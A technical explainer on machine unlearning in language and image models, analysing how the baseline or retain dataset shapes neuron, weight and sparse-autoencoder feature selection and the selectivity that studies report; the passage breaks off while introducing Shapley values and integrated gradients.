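# How the choice of baseline dataset changes what unlearning appears to remove

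## Forget sets, retain sets and the four jobs of a baseline

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The target may be one person's data, the text of a novel, or a skill such as writing malware. The model should get worse at the target and stay as good as it was at the rest, and these two aims are in tension. Researchers use one dataset to represent the target and another to represent the rest. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, observe that most work concentrates on effective forgetting and does not analyze in detail the data that should stay.

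Most current research concerns large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It does this using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers it receives into one new number, its activation. The model's weights, often billions of them, determine how strongly one activation influences another. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is close to zero if the model gave it a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes that change. Many unlearning methods reverse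 this procedure on selected text, changing the weights to raise the loss.

### Two meanings of unlearning

The word "unlearning" covers two different goals, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call targeted removal and targeted suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removal means undoing the influence of particular training examples on the model, and interest in it grew out of the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Suppression means making certain content less likely to appear in the model's outputs, wherever the ability to produce it came from.

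Removing information and suppressing output can each succeed without the other. Suppose an engineer deletes every document containing a certain phone number and trains a new model on the rest. The removal is perfect, but as Bogen and colleagues point out, the new model may still produce that number because it has learned from other phone numbers what phone numbers look like. A model may also stop giving an answer while the information stays in its weights.

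Work on dangerous or unwanted skills belongs mostly with the second goal. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) define unlearning as "removing ability on a dataset" that exemplifies a behaviour or skill. They hope that their method, which deletes neurons, eradicates the skill rather than covering it up, but they measure a fall in performance.

The choice of datasets depends heavily on the goal of unlearning. When the goal is to undo the influence of particular examples, those examples are the target, and the researcher can in principle list them. Suppressing a skill, such as writing Python, requires a dataset that stands for the whole skill, but a set of a thousand Python files is only a sample.

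### Why the retain set is always a stand-in

The textbook definition of unlearning assumes a simple case, in which a model has learned from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and must forget part of it. In the notation of *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), that part is the forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$, and the retain set is everything else, $\mathcal{D}_R = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_F$. The ideal result is the retrained model, which learns from $\mathcal{D}_R$ alone.

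That retain set is nearly all of the training data, which is too much to work with. According to *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026), methods usually train on a small subset of it and are tested on various other subsets, together with datasets unrelated to the target. Chang and Lee also call testing on all of it impractical. Skills pose a further problem because their complement isn't defined. Removing Python from a model's abilities would presumably leave Java and English prose. But loops, variable names and the habit of breaking a task into functions are common to Python and many other languages, and a list of documents can't determine whether they belong to the target or to the rest.

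So every study picks a stand-in, and three public benchmarks supply much of the material.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) comes closest to the textbook case. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. They trained an existing model further on all the pairs, then used unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The other authors form the retain set, and two more test sets cover real authors and world facts, which are further from the target. Because the invented authors never existed, the researchers control every source of knowledge about them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning. Its retain set is complete only with respect to those 4,000 pairs, though, and doesn't list what the model learned earlier. Maini and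 colleagues acknowledge that outside their benchmark an exact retain set is just as hard to find as a forget set. Even within TOFU, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps 400 non-target items out of training and tests on those, to mimic a situation where nobody can go through all the data.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a test of hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions approximate dangerous knowledge without stating the most dangerous information. The team also supplies separate forget sets for training, which consist of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub.

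*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, to test what models learn in training. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Unlearning studies have since adopted it to measure general utility, meaning performance on broad material far from the target. Some use only part of it. For example, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) measures forgetting on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP and retention on a subset of MMLU.

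Another kind of stand-in, the neighbour set, consists of retained examples that resemble the forget set in some respect. If the forget set includes the question "When was J. K. Rowling born?", Chang and Lee would count questions about Mark Twain (another writer) and Emma Watson (who acted in the Harry Potter films) as neighbours. They would also count "When was Nelson Mandela born?", which shares only the form of the sentence.

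### Four jobs, and possibly four datasets

A baseline dataset is any dataset that stands for normal behaviour in a comparison. In an unlearning study, the baseline is the retain set, and it can do four separate jobs. The running example here is the removal of Python skill, which Pochinkov and Schoots studied using three datasets: Python files, a larger collection of code in many languages that includes those files, and the Pile, a big collection of general text.

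The first job is choosing which parts of the network to alter. Selective pruning records how active each neuron is on Python files and on the baseline, then deletes the neurons that are relatively more active on Python. A neuron that activates on any kind of source code would be deleted if the baseline were newspaper prose, but kept if it were Java and C, because the neuron would be active on those too.

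A baseline can also limit how the model changes during training. The researcher trains the model to do badly on Python and adds a penalty for any change on the baseline. The dataset used in the penalty is called the training retain set.

Measuring the side effects of unlearning requires a test retain set. This might be MMLU, a set of Java exercises, or fresh samples of the kind of text used in the penalty.

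The fourth job is to help researchers choose a method's settings, such as how many neurons to delete, how long to train, or how heavily to weigh the penalty, and decide when to stop and which version of the model to keep. Pochinkov and Schoots mention two possible stopping rules, a maximum drop in accuracy on the retain set or a minimum drop on the forget set. Chang and Lee tuned each method until its forgetting score lay between 0.65 and 0.75, so that they could compare side effects at similar levels of forgetting. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 1,540 MMLU questions for choosing settings, separate from the 14,079 for the final test. A researcher who tunes on the test questions will get an inflated figure for what the model kept.

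Each of the four jobs can use a different dataset. One could pick neurons by comparing Python with Java, restrain the training with Wikipedia articles, stop when accuracy on the Pile has fallen by five points, and report MMLU scores. Published work also mixes datasets. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of general biology and ordinary programming text, but trained with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method performed better with it. They tested on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used Wikitext for training and MMLU for testing.

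### Where the retain set enters the training objective

Four training objectives recur in the literature, all of them to be minimized. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset written beneath it.

**Gradient ascent** lowers the probability of the forget set's text, and the retain set doesn't appear:

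$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This quantity has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

**Gradient difference** adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which is the second term:

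$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{ref}$, and eases off on text that has already become much less likely than it was:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

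The positive number $\beta$ controls the easing off, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. NPO alone doesn't use the retain set either, but researchers often add a retain term, and Zhang and colleagues got their best TOFU results that way. The term can be the ordinary loss, as in gradient difference, or a penalty on the distance between the new model's predictions and the original's. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives two versions of this penalty, one using squared differences of log-probabilities and the other using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

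**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works on activations inside the network. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, credit it to Li and colleagues and write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{frozen}(x)\right\|^2$$

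where $h(x)$ stands for the activations at one selected layer. The first term drags the activations on forget text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second, where the retain set enters, holds the activations on retain text near those of the untouched original. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. In a closely related method, which uses the same kind of retain term, Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 for one model and 7 for another after a search.

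In each of these formulas, the retain term averages only over the examples in $\mathcal{D}_R$. If the retain set contains no Java, the objective does not directly penalize damage to the model's Java skills. Those skills may still survive because they share mechanisms with something that is in the set.

### Selectivity

A method that wrecks the whole model will also wreck its Python, so a fall on the forget set means little alone. The usual remedy is to subtract. Let $A$ be a score before unlearning and $A'$ the score after it. The selectivity of the change with respect to a baseline dataset $B$ is the drop on the forget set minus the drop on $B$:

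$$S(B) = (A_F - A'_F) - (A_B - A'_B)$$

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes a series of RMU runs that differ in learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0.8675 on the forget set and 0.875 on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget score after | Retain score after | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.2275 | 0.7575 | 0.52 |
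| 0.000009 | 0.035 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.00001 | 0.025 | 0.4425 | 0.41 |
| 0.00002 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 0.00004 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With the same method, a researcher who insists on a forget score of zero ends up with a model that has also lost most of its other knowledge. One who goes by selectivity chooses the model in the first row, which still gets a fair amount of the target material right.

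Selectivity also depends on the model's starting score and on which round of unlearning is reported. Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%, so one of Li and colleagues' models, which started at 42.9% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, could lose only about 18 points, however thorough the removal. Researchers also often report the best value from a series of rounds. Pochinkov and Schoots give the largest gap they saw between code and the Pile over 50 rounds of deletion, which was 59.6 percentage points for one model of 1.3 billion weights. They used the Pile to help choose the neurons, to measure the side effects and to help pick the round.

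$S(B)$ always involves a baseline $B$. If the model, the forget set and the method stay fixed and only the baseline changes, the effect on the reported removal depends on the baseline's job. Changing the test retain set leaves the weights the same but changes the list of side effects. Changing the dataset that is used to choose the neurons or restrain the training produces a different model, perhaps one that has lost Java along with Python. Changing the dataset that is used to decide when to stop may lead the researcher to choose a different row of the table.

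## Scores that compare importance on two datasets

Many unlearning methods begin by choosing which parts of the network to alter. They give each part a contrast score, which measures its importance on the forget set relative to its importance on a baseline dataset, and then delete or weaken the highest-scoring parts. Selective pruning, the method of Pochinkov and Schoots, scores neurons with a single fraction, so the effect of changing the baseline is easy to work out. Other methods score individual weights or learned features, and some use a difference instead of a ratio, but nearly all of them need a second dataset for comparison.

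### How selective pruning works

Most neurons in a language model have activations close to zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as the default value and measure a neuron's importance by how far it departs from zero. They define four measures. Below, $z$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on a token, $\Pr_D$ is a share of the tokens in dataset $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over those tokens:

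$$I_{freq}(D,n)=\Pr\nolimits_D(z>0)\qquad I_{abs}(D,n)=\mathbb{E}_D\,|z|$$

$$I_{rms}(D,n)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[z^2]}\qquad I_{std}(D,n)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(z-\bar z)^2]}$$

The frequency measure is the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive. The mean absolute activation also reflects how strong the activations are, and the root mean square gives extra weight to the largest ones. The standard deviation measures variation around the neuron's own average, $\bar z$. The rationale is that a neuron with a constant output carries no information, however large that output is. Pochinkov and Schoots used the mean absolute activation for most of their results because it performed well most consistently.

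The score divides importance on the forget set by importance on the retain set. A small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero:

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{forget},n)}{I(D_{retain},n)+\epsilon}$$

A neuron that matters equally on both datasets scores about 1. The pruning itself is a loop:

1. Run the model on a sample of each dataset (100,000 next-token predictions) and calculate every neuron's importance on both.
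2. Score the neurons and delete the top 2%, by setting the weights into and out of them to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on both datasets.
4. Return to step 1 with the pruned model. After 50 rounds no neurons are left.

The scores need recalculating because when part of a network is deleted, another part sometimes takes over its work. In a trial on a model with 1.3 billion weights, deleting a small number of neurons all at once worked about as well as deleting the same number in stages. But with larger one-off deletions, accuracy on code sometimes rose as more neurons were deleted.

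### How well the skills came apart

Pochinkov and Schoots used three pairs of datasets. They paired the Pile with a collection of code in many languages, and that collection with its own Python files. They also split ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, into birds and everything else. For each pair, they tried forgetting each of the two datasets.

OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, illustrates the trade-off when the target is code. Accuracy on code fell by about 35% when accuracy on the Pile fell by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on the Pile fell by 20%. The gap between the two falls doubled, from 30 points to 60, while the side effects quadrupled, so a researcher who reports the largest gap will tend to report a heavily damaged model. The results look similar for perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity rose 64-fold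 on code when it doubled on the Pile, so the loss rose by about 4.2 on code and 0.7 on the Pile.

For four smaller models, the largest gaps over 50 rounds depended on which neurons the method deleted. Attention neurons help carry information between token positions, while feed-forward neurons process each position separately.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
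|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Pythia is the exception, with no real difference between the two kinds. Its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialized.

Birds separated well from other images. Python separated less well from code in general than code did from the Pile. Mechanisms shared between Python and other languages would explain this, but so would the presence of Python files in the code baseline. If a share $c$ of the baseline's test tokens is Python, the drop in accuracy on the whole test set is a weighted average of the drops on Python and on other languages. The measured gap between Python and the whole test set is then $(1-c)$ times the true gap between Python and other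 languages. With $c = 0.2$, a true gap of 50 percentage points would appear as 40.

A baseline can also be very close to the target. To reduce toxic language, Pochinkov and Schoots used highly toxic news comments as the forget set and civil comments from the same collection as the baseline. The share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, was more fragile. Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons lowered its MMLU score by 0.6 points, but a second round of deletion reduced the score to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second round deleted a few feed-forward neurons that the whole model depends on. A ratio does little to prevent this, since a neuron that is vital on both datasets can still rank at the top if it is somewhat more active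 on one of them.

If we ignore $\epsilon$, swapping the forget and retain sets turns each score into its reciprocal. This reverses the ranking, so the neurons that would have been deleted last are deleted first. Two importance measures can give similar rankings at one end and different rankings at the other, so the swap can also change which measure is more selective. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned to forget the Pile and retain code, mean absolute activation on feed-forward neurons was no longer the most selective choice, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than deleting at random. The swap may not be the only cause, because they also used a more lenient accuracy measure for this comparison. It ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely guesses.

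### Two neurons and a change of baseline

Suppose a researcher wants to remove Python and can delete one of two neurons. Neuron A responds to source code of any kind, and neuron B mostly to Python. The numbers are invented, and they stand for mean absolute activations:

| | Python | Prose | Other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the baseline is prose, A scores 8/0.5 = 16 and B scores 4/0.4 = 10. The researcher deletes A, and the model gets worse at coding in general. If the baseline is other code, A scores 8/8 = 1 and B scores 4/0.5 = 8. The researcher deletes B, and the model keeps A, which it uses for Java and C. Both decisions correctly apply the same formula to the same model and forget set.

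A baseline of prose needs very little code in it to reverse the order. If a share $m$ of the baseline is other code, the two scores are equal when

$$\frac{8}{0.5(1-m)+8m}=\frac{4}{0.4(1-m)+0.5m}$$

which gives $m \approx 0.041$. Neuron A is 16 times as active on code as on prose, so even 4% of code supplies a large part of its average.

| Baseline | Score of A | Score of B | First to go |
|---|---|---|---|
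| Prose | 16 | 10 | A |
| Prose with 4.1% other code | 9.9 | 9.9 | Tie |
| Prose with 10% other code | 6.4 | 9.8 | B |
| Other code | 1 | 8 | B |

### Forget data inside the baseline

The outcome is different if the stray text in the baseline comes from the forget set itself. Let a share $c$ of the baseline be forget data, and let $s$ be the score that a neuron would have against the clean baseline, so that its importance on clean retain data is $I_F/s$. The mean absolute activation over a mixture is the weighted average of the means over its parts. The new score is therefore

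$$s'=\frac{I_F}{(1-c)\,I_F/s+c\,I_F}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-c}{s}+c}$$

This expression increases with $s$, so the neurons keep their order. It can't exceed $1/c$, however specialized the neuron is, so with $c = 0.1$ the highest possible score is 10. Neurons A and B, which scored 16 and 10 against pure prose, score 6.4 and 5.3 when Python replaces a tenth of the prose. A is still removed first, but it would not be if Java and C made up that tenth instead. Epidemiologists face a related problem when a control group contains some cases.

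Selective pruning deletes a fixed share of the neurons in each round, so contamination of the baseline with forget data should make little difference to its choices. It matters more for a method that deletes every neuron above a fixed score. At $c = 0.1$, for example, a cut-off of 10 would select nothing. Contamination also compresses the scores, which makes their order more sensitive to sampling error. At the same $c$, clean scores of 100 and 1,000 become 9.2 and 9.9, and a modest sample might put them in the wrong order.

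The same formula holds for the frequency measure. For the root mean square, the order also stays the same, but the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{c}$, or about 3.2 when $c$ is a tenth. For the standard deviation, the order can change, because the variance of a mixture also depends on how far apart the two averages are.

This arithmetic matters for the Pile, which is about 10% code. Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out text labelled as coming from GitHub before comparing the Pile with code, and they expect that removing the remaining code would improve the separation slightly. Their forget set was code in many languages, probably much like the code in the Pile. If so, leaving the GitHub text in would have kept the scores below about 10 without changing their order much.

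The filter would matter more if the target were Python alone. Much of the GitHub text would then count as other code, and in the invented example, 4% other code is enough to keep neuron A from being deleted. The researcher would delete the Python neuron if the baseline were the unfiltered Pile, but the general coding neuron if the Pile were filtered.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, apply a contrast score to single weights. They work mainly with image classifiers, from which they remove a class of object, a person's face or a random handful of pictures. Their measure of importance is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For weight $i$ this comes to the average squared gradient of the loss $L$:

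$$I_D(i)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The value is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the loss on individual examples. The method selects a weight if its importance on the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance on the baseline. It then multiplies the weight by

$$\beta=\min\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_D(i)}{I_F(i)},\,1\right)$$

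where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The more specialized a weight is, the closer it moves to zero.

The baseline here is the full training set, including the forget data. Foster and colleagues chose it for speed, because importance on the full set needs calculating only once, after which the data can be thrown away. Importance on the retain set alone would need recalculating after every new forget request. *FiCABU* (2025), which adapts the method to small devices, gives the same reason.

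Foster and colleagues argue that substituting the full set for the retain set is harmless because the forget set is usually tiny, which makes the two importance values nearly identical. This is true of a typical weight, but much less true of the specialized weights that the method is meant to find. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data and a weight is 100 times as important on the forget set as on the retain set. Its importance on the full set is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times its importance on the retain set, so including the forget data roughly halves its score.

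The ceiling of $1/c$ applies directly, and this method does use a fixed threshold. For a weight's ratio against the full set to exceed a threshold of $\alpha$, its ratio against the retain set alone must exceed $(1-c)/(1/\alpha-c)$. The table lists this minimum ratio for the thresholds that Foster and colleagues used. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes, CIFAR-20 groups the same classes into 20 larger ones, and ResNet18 and ViT are two types of image model.

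| What the model should forget | Share of data | Highest possible score | Threshold α | Ratio needed against retain set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CIFAR-100 class, ResNet18 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| A CIFAR-20 class, ResNet18 | 5% | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| A CIFAR-20 class, ViT | 5% | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| One class within a CIFAR-20 group, ViT | 1% | 100 | 25 | 33 |
| One face among 105 people, ResNet18 | about 1% | about 105 | 50 | about 95 |

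The same threshold of 10 is thus nearly twice as demanding when the forget set is a twentieth of the data as when it is a hundredth. At a tenth, it would select no weights, and Foster and colleagues mention 5–10% as the most that experiments typically try to forget. They searched for good settings on only two classes, then raised the threshold to 50 for faces because faces resemble one another much more than the CIFAR classes do. Including the forget data in the baseline also weakens the dampening. With $\lambda = 1$, even a weight that matters only for the forget set keeps a share $c$ of its value.

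The method did well on the task where this matters least, removing rockets from a CIFAR-100 model. It changed 1.7% of the weights, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to zero on rockets and from 76.3% to 74.5% on the other classes. Pochinkov and Schoots ran selective pruning on the same task with a different model and got a result very similar to that of dampening. Both methods brought accuracy on rockets to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4% with pruning and to 88.9% with dampening.

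Later descriptions of the method use different baselines. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) defines the score as the ratio of importance on the forget set to importance on the retain set, which has no upper limit. It also describes a variant that scores each weight relative to its layer, by dividing its ratio by the largest in that layer. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) still used the full training set as the baseline, with a threshold of ten times the mean importance. Its forget set is a single record, so the ratio's upper limit is high.

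The method has had less success with language models. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tested it on hazardous biology with thresholds from 0.1 to 5. They used only WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options. Among the settings that kept at least 99% of accuracy on selected MMLU questions, the best one still left the model answering 99.4% of the hazardous questions correctly.

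### Features that fire on the forget set but rarely elsewhere

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Many of these features respond to a recognizable topic, which makes them attractive targets for unlearning.

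In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) chose features by how often they were active. The forget set was text related to biological weapons from the WMDP project, and the baseline was Wikipedia articles from WikiText. They discarded every feature active on more than a set share of WikiText tokens, for example 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set. Whenever a top-ranked feature became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. In their case study, setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect.

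A filter of this kind can discard the features most typical of the forget data if the baseline also contains such data. Suppose a tenth of the retain corpus were weapons-related text. A feature active on 30% of forget tokens and no others would then be active on 3% of the retain corpus, and the 1% filter would discard it. A similar feature active on only 5% of forget tokens would reach 0.5% and pass. A ratio would have kept both features.

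In practice, using WikiText as the baseline can make features for ordinary biology look specific to hazardous text. The feature that Farrell and colleagues studied most closely responds to passages on evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on WMDP text but only 2.6 on general web text. Forcing the activation to about −20 changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Like neuron A, the feature stands out against general text, although it covers ordinary biology. Farrell and colleagues limit their claim of small side effects to subjects other than biology.

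Later studies have kept the procedure and changed the baseline. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* replaces WikiText with WMDP's collection of safe biology text and gives 0.0001 as an example of the cut-off. At that cut-off, a feature active on one safe biology token in a thousand is excluded, whereas earlier a feature could be active on one Wikipedia token in a hundred and still qualify. The article presents its selection as a light modification. It also describes Farrell and colleagues as having used safe biology text, but they name WikiText, so readers who rely on that description would miss the change of baseline.

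The change also complicates the article's main comparison. The best variant of its method lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU, which scrambles activations on forget text. But RMU used WikiText as its retain set, which the article acknowledges may have taught the RMU models to treat all biology as dangerous. That would make the article's own method look better on questions that touch on biology. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from their different baselines.

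Muhamed and colleagues return to a ratio score with WikiText as the baseline. They divide a feature's mean squared activation on the forget set by the same quantity on WikiText, and keep the features in the top 5% (the top 10% for cybersecurity). For biology, this leaves roughly 800 of about 16,000 features. From the features that pass, they select the 20 or 30 most active on the forget set, without further comparison to WikiText. Because the cut-off is a percentile, compressing the scores would not change which features pass.

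Muhamed and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dividing. Suppose the model's output changes in proportion to a feature's activation, by an amount that differs from feature to feature. The effect of switching a feature off is then its mean squared activation multiplied by an unknown sensitivity. Dividing the effect on one dataset by the effect on the other cancels the sensitivity, so there is no need to measure it. The argument assumes that a feature has the same sensitivity on both datasets, and it applies only to switching the feature off. In their best runs, Muhamed and colleagues instead force the features to −500, which is a far larger intervention.

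Their method also uses the baseline to decide when to intervene. It does so only when the share of a text's tokens on which the chosen features are active is above the 95th percentile for WikiText. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) sets its trigger in a similar way, by fixing the share of retain examples that may activate it by mistake. If those examples include no ordinary biology, this setting doesn't limit how often harmless biology questions will activate the trigger.

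Muhamed and colleagues' method reduced accuracy to 29.6% on the hazardous biology questions that the original model reliably answered, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. They then stopped comparing datasets and instead chose 20 features whose published descriptions matched the word "Biology". This also did better than RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method. The questions used to measure side effects covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so a model that had lost much of its general biology knowledge could still have passed.

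In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use a closer baseline and test nearer to the target. Their retain corpus is abstracts on general biology for the biology target, and passages on subjects such as databases and data structures for cybersecurity. They select the features that are active on the most tokens in the forget set relative to the retain set, then keep those whose ratio of total activation between the two sets exceeds a threshold τ. That ratio has the same form as the score in selective pruning. They then train the model to suppress these features, so the change stays in the weights.

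In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing. Accuracy on school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1%; with RMU, it fell to 67.8%. The selected features mostly concerned viruses, disease transmission and biological threats. In a smaller model, two of the selected features were labelled as being about flowers and financial crises, but the flower feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the financial crisis feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. A comparison with biology abstracts can't show that a feature is also used for financial news, because both datasets contain hardly any.

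| Study | Baseline for choosing features | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | WikiText | Active on at most, e.g., 1% of baseline tokens, then the most frequent on the forget set |
| *Don't Forget It!* | Safe biology text | The same, with a cut-off of, e.g., 0.01% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | WikiText | Ratio in the top 5% or 10%, then the 20 or 30 most active on the forget set |
| Ashuach and colleagues | General biology, or ordinary computing text | Largest difference in counts, then a ratio of at least τ |

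### Subtracting instead of dividing

A contrast score can also be a difference. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (November 2026), Hatua, Cano and Subudhi ranked features by their mean activation on one TOFU author minus their mean activation on the retained authors. They weakened the top 50 to 500 features, with no minimum score.

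Subtracting the scores makes the choice of neurons much less sensitive to small impurities in the baseline. With a prose baseline, the invented neurons A and B have differences of 7.5 and 3.6. Other code must make up about 53% of the baseline before B overtakes A, compared with 4% for the ratio. Mixing a fraction $c$ of forget data into the baseline multiplies every difference by $(1-c)$, which doesn't change the order of the neurons.

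The drawback of using the difference is that it favours neurons that are strongly active everywhere. A neuron with mean activations of 0.2 on Python and 0.001 on prose has a ratio of 200, but its difference is only 0.199, so it would rank far below A. Researchers who want to remove general coding skill might prefer the difference for its stability, while those who want to keep that skill would need a baseline with plenty of other code.

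No formula helps if the network's parts don't separate the two datasets. Hatua and colleagues varied the number of features from about 4,000 to 64,000. In GPT-2 Large, the ratio of the loss increase on the forgotten author to that on the retained authors rose from 1.08 (almost no selectivity) with the fewest features to 5.52 with the most. Among the 2,048 features with the highest contrast, the overlap between those active on forgotten and retained authors fell from 90% to 47% over the same range. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap rose to more than 99%, and the extra features brought no benefit.

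Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, use a difference to remove objects and artistic styles from models that generate images. Their baseline is a prompt with the target left out, such as "a table" for "a golf ball on the table". For each connection in the network they calculate

$$S=\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are its average importance for images generated with and without the target, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. A connection scores above zero only if the increase is larger than its normal variation. A more varied set of baseline prompts would probably increase $\sigma_b$ and so protect more connections.

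When a model must forget several things at once, each target also serves as a baseline for the others. Deng and colleagues keep any connection that responds to a large enough share of the targets, reasoning that it must serve image generation in general. Suppose that share is one half. With three targets, the method deletes a connection that responds to only one of them, golf balls. If tennis balls are added as a fourth target and the connection responds to those too, the method keeps it because it responds to two of the four.

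## Baselines in other attribution methods

Contrast scores are one of many attribution methods, which divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs or internal parts. All of them measure importance against some alternative. For example, a bank's model that scores loan applicants requires a number for income, so a researcher who wants to know how much income mattered has to substitute a different number. The result depends on which number the researcher picks.

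### Crediting the inputs of a prediction

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version called Baseline Shapley, in which the players are the model's input features. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $x'$ the baseline input and $N$ the set of features. If the features in a subset $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values, the model's output is

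$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

The credit for feature $i$ is the average change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual one, over all the orders in which the features could switch:

$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus i}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup i)-v(S)\big)$$

Integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, instead moves all the features from baseline to actual values together, along a straight line. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

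$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

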